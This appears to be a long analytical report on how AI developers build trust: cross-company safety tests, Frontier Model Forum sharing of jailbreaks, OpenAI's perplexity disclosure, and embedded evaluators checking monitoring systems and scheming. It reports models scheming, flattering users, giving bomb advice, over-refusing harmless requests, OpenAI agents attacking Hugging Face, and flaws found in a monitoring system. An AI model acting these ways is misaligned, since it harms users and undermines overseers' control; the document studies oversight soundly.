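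Stafford and Trager find the same pattern in the history of the NPT. In 1958 American intelligence judged several countries capable of building nuclear weapons within ten years. Some of them objected to the superpowers' draft treaty, which was revised starting in 1967 to guarantee access to civilian nuclear technology. These countries were close enough to building weapons to be worth persuading, but not so close that they refused any deal. Swango, a historian whom Stafford and Trager cite, disputes that the treaty traded civilian technology for giving up nuclear weapons, because the United States didn't consider itself committed to helping every state that gave them up, and it helped some states that stayed outside the treaty.

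It is also unclear whether the sharing made the world safer. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that countries that joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons program. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a "robust debate" about whether the IAEA system has done more harm than good. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but alliances also kept some countries from building them, and no one can observe how many would have them without the treaty.

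### From states to companies

A few crises are a poor sample of how weaker states behave. The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024, and most of those inspections never make the news. Iraq and Iran are famous because inspection there broke down, so studying only those two would make openness seem to depend more on the stronger side's restraint than it does. Routine inspections alone, however, would not show what happens when the weaker state fears an attack. Fear of how the stronger side would use what it learned seems to matter most where the two are already enemies and the weaker one still has something to protect.

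Alder can hire Birch's engineers, copy its methods or buy the company. All of these may be bad for Birch's owners, but none is comparable to the fall of a government. Alder can't bomb its rival, and Birch can sue. Birch can therefore take more risk than Iraq could, and a company that closes itself off out of fear of its rival is less like Iraq than it first appears.

Other differences make openness harder for companies. South Africa could show inspectors how much uranium it had made and where it was, but a developer that says it has deleted a dangerous model has no comparable way to show that nobody kept a copy. The NPT's bargain also relied on a fairly clear distinction between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. In AI, the knowledge that improves today's product often helps to build the next frontier model, so if Alder shared that knowledge, it might bring Birch closer to the technology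 Birch had agreed not to pursue.

Another reason the knowledge-sharing deal probably suits companies less well than states is that each improvement in an AI system can bring in customers at once. This corresponds to a high *α*, and in the model a high enough *α* rules out the deal at any gap. Alder and Birch would also have to explain to antitrust authorities why one of them was supplying its competitor with technology in return for the competitor's promise to stop doing research.

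## What have AI developers shown each other directly?

Competitors can let each other test their models without trading any technology. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, without an outside evaluator. They published the results on August 27.

### Testing a rival's released models

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's models through its API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two that reason at length before they answer, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Any customer could buy access to these models, but each company also relaxed some of the filters around its own models to keep those filters from interfering with the tests. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

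*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results. In the largest test, a version of Claude played the users in thousands of simulated conversations, and Claude also scored the tested models' behavior. No model from either company was "egregiously misaligned", and OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users cause harm when their instructions encouraged it. They gave detailed advice on making bombs and planning terrorist attacks, usually after a simple request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. But o3 refused harmless requests more often than the other models, though only in about 4% of these deliberately extreme scenarios.

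OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results for Claude. In one test, the model's instructions contained a password and simulated users tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made up more answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least often.

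Each company had a commercial motive to make the other look bad, so the most credible findings are those that favored the rival. Anthropic gained nothing by reporting that o3 was at least as well behaved as its own models. Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4o is weaker evidence, although it ran the same tests on its own models. It published only selected excerpts and summaries of the conversations, so readers can't check most of them. Both companies warned against exact comparisons. OpenAI had found some of its test prompts by attacking its own models, which probably made those prompts less effective against Claude. Anthropic used Claude as the judge, although Claude usually couldn't see which model it was scoring.

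The exercise covered only released models, and neither company learned what the other was training or how fast it was progressing. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after Anthropic had finished testing but before the results came out, so the public read about the flaws of models that OpenAI had already begun to replace. Anthropic couldn't read the OpenAI models' private reasoning, which ruled out some of its tests. It also left out o3-pro because Anthropic's tools didn't work with that model. Each company controls its own API, so it could prevent further tests by closing the other's account.

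Both companies got something useful. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they had learned from OpenAI's results about limitations in Anthropic's own models. But neither company had to reveal a secret its rival could have used to overtake it. In Kydd's model of trust, such a low-stakes gesture is weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that planned to exploit its rival would have agreed to it too.

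### Warnings among members of the Frontier Model Forum

Six companies exchange more sensitive information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that began work in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that they had all signed a voluntary agreement covering three kinds of information:

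- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data;
- threats, such as groups that try to steal models or tamper with them;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement covers a company's pace, plans, computing power and training methods only if they relate to one of these risks. A member that wanted to prove it had slowed down would therefore have to do so outside the agreement.

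According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement also limits members to using the information for listed purposes related to safety and security, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations or creating training data to fix a known safety problem. Compliance is hard to check, for the reason Schelling's work suggests. If Birch describes how its model became good at finding security holes, Alder could use the description to design a safety test or to build a better coding model, and Birch may never find out which.

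Jailbreaks carry much less of this risk. If Birch sends Alder a prompt that defeats Birch's safeguards, Alder can try the prompt on its own model and doesn't have to trust Birch. A warning about a dangerous capability in Birch's unreleased model is harder to use, because Alder can't test that model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum reported in May that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it didn't describe any of them, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchange has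 achieved.

The agreement is not public, and a participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that this makes it impossible to tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The Forum's announcement, progress update and May brief mention no minimum contribution. If there is none, a member could collect everyone else's warnings and offer few of its own. The other members would find it hard to prove that it was withholding anything, because it might have had nothing to report.

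The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a loss of competitive position, so it wants to keep voluntary exchanges separate from mandatory incident reports to governments. If telling Alder about a near miss could create a legal duty to report it, Birch might tell nobody. This concern is reasonable, but the companies that support the Forum would also have to file the mandatory reports, and the separation lets competitors learn of a danger that the public doesn't know about.

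Companies outside the Forum, such as xAI and the French developer Mistral, don't get its warnings. A smaller developer may have the same flaws in its models and fewer people to find them, so it could benefit more from a warning than any member. But a working jailbreak is dangerous if it leaks, so members have reason to be careful about admitting smaller developers. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. Members also cooperate against outsiders. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to the web article *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg.

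Nvidia announced a second group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It develops and shares tools for AI safety and cyber defense and has more than 100 members. Microsoft belongs to both groups. Hugging Face and Mistral joined the alliance, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Hugging Face and OpenAI are therefore in different groups. Asked whether members would share information with rivals, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy conceded that some would always ask whether sharing was best for their own company.

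### A record of OpenAI's progress

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how fast the company's models had been improving. His post for OpenAI, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and code. In later stages, called post-training, a developer teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

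OpenAI measures progress in pretraining by log-perplexity, the measure of prediction error behind Liang and colleagues' audit. The company uses text that the model didn't see in training. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the one that actually came *i*-th a probability of *p*ᵢ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its log-perplexity is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3, or about 1.03. If a better model raises the last probability to 0.2, log-perplexity falls to 0.80. Raising the first from 0.9 to 1 instead would lower it by only 0.04, so the same increase in probability lowers log-perplexity most on the tokens the model predicts worst.

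Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table converts OpenAI's figures, assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| **GPT-4** | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
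| **A 2026 model** | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| **Range where OpenAI expects new capabilities** | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki associates these small differences in score with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could converse fluently, and GPT-4 could reason productively in steps. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to the model that scored 0.76, which began to solve them one after another. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He also doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and OpenAI may not be testing for it.

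Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that publishing them put OpenAI at a real disadvantage. He said the chart showed little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 on, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. A rival could conclude that pretraining was improving quickly again and spend more on it. As in the models of racing, such news might lead a competitor to hurry.

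Rivals learned less about OpenAI's exact position because the test text comes from the company's private code. They can see how quickly OpenAI improved on this text, but they can't measure their own models on it or tell from the scores how OpenAI achieved the improvement. The private test therefore makes the disclosure less harmful to OpenAI's competitive position, but also much harder to verify.

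### What log-perplexity can miss

Two developers' models can predict text equally well and still get different scores, because their tokenizers split the text into tokens differently. Suppose both models give a file the same probability, so that −ln *p* adds up to 900 over the whole file. If Alder's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, Alder's log-perplexity is 0.90. If Birch's tokenizer splits it into 900 tokens, Birch's log-perplexity is 1.00. This difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score.

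The same problem could affect comparisons among OpenAI's own models, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentioned a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are. That might explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4. The researcher Toby Ord also worried that the chart's shape could result from how OpenAI measured. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, and noted that OpenAI admits its test set is small. With a small set, a few unusual files can affect the result.

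A model's score also depends on the text used to test it. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that a single perplexity score usually mixes many kinds of language, and they built a benchmark that measures hundreds of them. A model could improve greatly on computer code and very little on medicine. OpenAI's score covers only code, and Pachocki conceded that this is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Training a model on more of OpenAI's other code would probably also improve its score without making it more capable in general.

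A more serious limitation is that log-perplexity misses what a model gains after pretraining. Pachocki himself pointed out that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but its log-perplexity was about the same. Mowshowitz concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Anyone tracking only log-perplexity in those years would have thought progress had nearly stopped.

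The score also has an unknown minimum, because no model can perfectly predict what a programmer will write next. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error if the minimum for OpenAI's code is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. The score will therefore seem to improve more slowly as it approaches the minimum, even though each small step may bring a large gain in intelligence.

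### A common limit on pretraining

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable, and thinks AI could produce a rapid series of pretraining advances "as soon as 2027". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he proposed no number or date for the first limit.

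A limit on log-perplexity, unlike one on computing power, would still bind a developer that finds a more efficient training method. For that reason, a METR employee, speaking personally, wrote that perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, though he wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure.

Even with a common test, the limit would affect unequal developers differently. Suppose everyone agrees to stop at 0.70. Alder, at 0.72, would have to stop almost at once, while Birch, at 0.80, could keep improving until it had nearly caught up. A developer that is behind therefore has more reason to support the limit, unless it expects to overtake the leader soon. Nobody can currently tell which developer would have to stop first under a limit on OpenAI's scale.

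A limit would also change which way developers want to cheat. A developer trying to impress customers wants a low log-perplexity, but one close to a limit wants a high one. It could choose harder test text, report the score of a weaker model, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its resources into post-training. An auditor could prevent the first by choosing the text. Inspectors would need to account for the developer's computing power to detect a hidden model. Only the additional measurements that Pachocki mentions could reveal large gains from post-training.

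### How could a rival check the figures?

A rival can't repeat OpenAI's test, because it would need both the private code and the models as they were before post-training. It could instead ask for a new test on text that both companies can use. An outside auditor could write or collect this text after the developers had committed to their models, and both developers could report their scores per character. Liang and colleagues' cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm OpenAI's score on this text, but not that OpenAI had submitted its best model.

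An evaluator with access to OpenAI's systems could rerun the original test more easily. METR may already have seen similar figures at Anthropic while measuring the company's progress. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains these figures, but says he has no inside information.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in OpenAI's post or TechCrunch's coverage of it that any other developer had agreed to the proposal. Hindustan Times reported that other laboratories' scores were unavailable. Eight days after OpenAI's post, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, even if the scores weren't comparable, because the trend within each company would be informative. PYMNTS reported an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that laboratories' scores aren't directly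 comparable, and cited Google DeepMind researchers' view that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

The other companies can't plausibly claim to have no figures to publish, because pretraining works by lowering this same kind of error. But their silence is hard to interpret, because leaders and laggards both have reasons to hide their positions, and either may consider the measure misleading. Anthropic had already said it supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Mowshowitz wrote that the company prefers to evaluate capabilities directly but has not named a specific alternative to log-perplexity.

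Altman suggested that discussing perplexity could help the signatories of the White House Accord develop their promised standards. On December 3, officials met with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) don't include a limit on log-perplexity or a promise to publish it.

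## What do evaluators placed inside a developer make known?

The auditors that the Accord's signatories promised to hire could be trusted intermediaries between Alder and Birch, because they could examine figures that a company would never show a competitor. They have to see enough of Alder's work to assess it accurately and say enough for Birch to believe their assessment, without revealing anything Birch could use.

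A human evaluator can already do this job without the computing cluster that Baker and colleagues propose, and can investigate surprises that nobody thought to test for. But developers limit what evaluators may see, whom they may question and what they may publish, and these limits determine how much anyone else learns.

### Three sets of terms

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, OpenAI ran a pilot of embedded evaluation with one researcher each from two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The day after the pilot ended, METR started a longer assessment of Anthropic, and it published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research,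 tests whether AI models scheme against their developers and set out its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | July 21 to August 11 | August 12 to October 29 | Four months, announced November 16 |
| **Question** | Does OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents work? | Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Do models try to subvert the safeguards around them? |
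| **Access** | Internal code and documents | Internal data, but not the unreleased models themselves | Agreed models, periods and questions |
| **Staff interviews** | Some technical staff | About 15, with the most sensitive topics excluded | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| **What the developer may redact** | Sensitive information | Anything not public | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavorable |
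| **May the evaluator reveal that there were redactions?** | Not independently | Yes | Yes |
| **Publication** | A broad summary | A redacted report and a review of Anthropic's own risk report | Two reports |

In each case the developer decided whom to admit. OpenAI can also approve individual members of many of the teams it admitted in November, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) METR also supplies the embedded evaluators that Anthropic pledged in September. Those evaluators are supposed to stay, whereas METR's separate assessment of Anthropic had a fixed question and an end date.

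The terms differ most in what the evaluator may say about missing information. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a summary. METR and Redwood reported finding several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Because the evaluators couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, readers couldn't tell whether the summary had been censored. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

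METR had more freedom at Anthropic, where it could reveal that the company had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Apollo has similar rights at OpenAI and calls this "meta-transparency".

A made-up example shows why the right to mention redactions is valuable. Suppose that 20 of 100 assessments find a serious problem and that developers redact the problem from half of those reports. They also redact harmless trade secrets from 30 of the other 80. If evaluators can't mention redactions, 90 reports appear to have no serious problem, but 10 of them (11%) hide one. If evaluators can mention redactions, readers can trust the 50 reports that show neither problems nor redactions. Another 40 show redactions but no problems, and a quarter of those hide a serious problem. A developer that redacts only harmless trade secrets then looks worse than it is, so it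 has a reason to redact less.

### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed to

In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". The November agreements give four organizations different tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people to examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting safeguards, that demanding tests don't provoke such behavior, that models haven't attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.
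- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR can choose what to investigate. It also expects to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.
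- **Goodfire** will analyze the inner workings of models as they train and help OpenAI correct unwanted behavior.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that Goodfire had rejected an OpenAI acquisition offer of more than $5 billion, so the company may value its independence. But an evaluator that helps fix a training run is badly placed to judge that run for outsiders.

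The other three have more conventional assessment tasks but still work within narrow limits. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can consult code, training data and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, or because providing it isn't technically feasible. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than one METR had proposed in October. METR wrote then that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

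Much of the criticism concerns conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reports her objections, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. An employee who knows the company is hiding something would probably not want OpenAI to hear about the meeting.

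Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from having one employee's misunderstanding published as fact, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that might contradict its account.

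OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

These replies show that the restrictions may loosen, but the November terms still don't match what Altman had promised. Most employees can't see everything either, but they can usually talk to a colleague without asking the company first. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", but concluded that the company had not met Altman's commitment. He found it more plausible that the program met OpenAI's obligations under the White House Accord, which is how the company described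 it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* put more weight on political pressure, noting that California had sued OpenAI that week over incidents in which the state said the company had lost control of its AI.

Narrow access can be enough to check a narrow claim. If Apollo wants to know whether a particular training run rewarded subversion, it may not need Slack messages about next year's products. But none of the four tasks covers how fast OpenAI's models are improving, so when the company published its perplexity figures six days later, outsiders still had no evaluator's report to compare them with.

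### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained them, and figures on staff, computing power and the code its employees wrote. METR also saw internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. Two of Anthropic's leading experts on the question met METR's team frequently, collected data and commented on its analysis. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data and its description of this help in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

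METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled applies only to well-specified tasks. It compares October 2026 with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the team held this view.

Part of the evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. After October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions varies, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) points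 out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. The published test scores therefore give stronger support to the claim that Anthropic sped up than to the claim that its pace doubled. METR's confidence in the larger claim also rested on evidence that the public can't see.

The newer unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. From the released models alone, one could argue that a single strong model, Claude Mythos, had produced a one-time jump and that progress had then continued at its old rate. Three of these newer models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that weren't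 in that estimate, and an outsider who followed only product launches could not have calculated it.

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this is a subjective estimate with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, a company that has doubled its pace would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without the additional help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

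Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't necessarily make the whole company faster. For example, a researcher who sets up experiments more quickly may still have to wait for shared computers to run them. In interviews, staff described AI mainly as an assistant. It let them try ideas, for instance, that they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement.

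Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons METR gave for thinking its estimate might be too high. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster, and the index measures tasks that are easy to grade. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. If METR had left after three weeks, as the evaluators at OpenAI did, it might have published a different conclusion.

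### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

Alongside its own assessment, METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged there that the speedup might already have exceeded two.

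METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that readers would have learned more if the company had said "roughly two". The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would also have been true if the figure had been 1.2, so readers couldn't tell how close to two the estimate was. An evaluator with access to the number can tell them without publishing the data behind it.

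METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger of AI automating research. The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in her own reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's safety policy. She wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

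Anthropic could have redacted the comparison between the two versions because one was private, but it let METR publish this unflattering finding shortly before the company was due to sell shares. This is some evidence that Anthropic didn't use its redaction right simply to suppress criticism, though it doesn't rule out that the company redacted something worse.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, because Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence,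 including its own tests of the model. An evaluator with other evidence can thus reach a firmer conclusion than the developer's data would justify.

### Who decides what the public may read?

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on its assessment. Anthropic's redactions covered most of the key evidence and included material on possible bottlenecks. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted material. A summary also replaced its detailed description of the data it had received.

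McCandlish, who is also responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on commercial grounds, warned that the details would give others a roadmap, and argued that faster competitors would increase the risks that worried METR. In the statement published by ETV Bharat, he added that the company was still weighing the decision and would soon release its own analysis of its pace.

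The argument about risk is strong for evidence of *how* Anthropic sped up, since a list of the training changes that helped most could be very useful to a rival. The argument is weaker for evidence of only *how much* the company sped up, such as staff survey results. Without the redacted pages, readers can't tell how much of each kind Anthropic removed. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over competitors, so a developer that cared only about profit could give the same explanation. METR recorded the explanation but didn't endorse it, which fits its complaint about how much readers had to take on trust.

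The published conclusions may also help rivals. A competitor now knows that Anthropic's progress has sped up, that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration, and that additional training compute didn't. It also knows that METR expects no obvious obstacle in the next year. A developer that is behind could reasonably respond by spending more on AI-assisted research. Redacting the details can slow a rival that wants to copy Anthropic's methods, but the rival still learns that such methods seem to work.

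A company can make its redactions more credible by having an outsider judge them. METR (2026) did this in March, when it read the full version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work and assessed the redactions against four criteria. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report on automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

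A developer could also let a second evaluator read the full assessment and say whether the evidence supports it. Readers would then have two independent judgments, while the trade secrets stayed inside the company. Mowshowitz went further and suggested that Congress obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. He would have liked fewer redactions but thought the existing ones were acceptable if Anthropic wouldn't have allowed the investigation without them.

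### An evaluator that depends on its host

A small nonprofit is much weaker than the company it evaluates. Mother Jones describes how two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They initially had only two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

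A developer can keep evaluators from finding important information by giving them too much to read, as well as too little. If its agents leave millions of messages, a team of three can check only a sample and must rely on software or on its staff to find the important ones. Evaluators embedded for months have more time to learn where to look, which is a reason to prefer them to visitors who come for a few days after an incident.

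Evaluators also need the company's help to interpret what they find. The two Anthropic researchers who worked closely with METR probably made its assessment much better, because they knew what the numbers meant and which comparisons would mislead. But they were also helping outsiders judge their own employer. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and did in a few cases where it considered the information too sensitive. METR couldn't have detected an internal model that was missing from every record it received, unless an interview or an unexplained use of computing power revealed it.

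METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for other research. A developer could therefore hurt METR by refusing to work with it again. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. It invited METR back after the critical review in May, and the next results were also inconvenient for the company.

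An evaluator's good relationship with one developer is weak evidence of what another developer would do. OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators different terms, including different amounts of time and access, though this may only reflect their different tasks. But if evaluators negotiate separately, a developer can give the most sensitive work to whichever one accepts the tightest restrictions. An evaluator that refuses the terms may just be replaced by a less demanding one. Common minimum terms would prevent this, and METR's October proposals give other evaluators something specific to ask for.

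The weakness matters most when a rival relies on the result. A developer that can pay to train new models on thousands of chips has ample money to prepare for a visit, while an evaluator may have to choose between checking one claim thoroughly and several superficially. If Birch knows that the evaluator had six days and saw only what Alder selected, it should give a favorable report less weight than one from a team that had months and chose its own questions.

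### Secrets that leave with the evaluator

CNA, citing Reuters, reports that developers worry evaluators could take confidential information to rivals. This is plausible because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator may later take a job at a competitor.

During the summer pilot, OpenAI required someone to accompany the evaluators on site, and the evaluators used company devices that never left the premises. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These precautions can stop an evaluator from copying a document, but the evaluator could still remember that a promising method worked, which may be the most valuable fact in the document.

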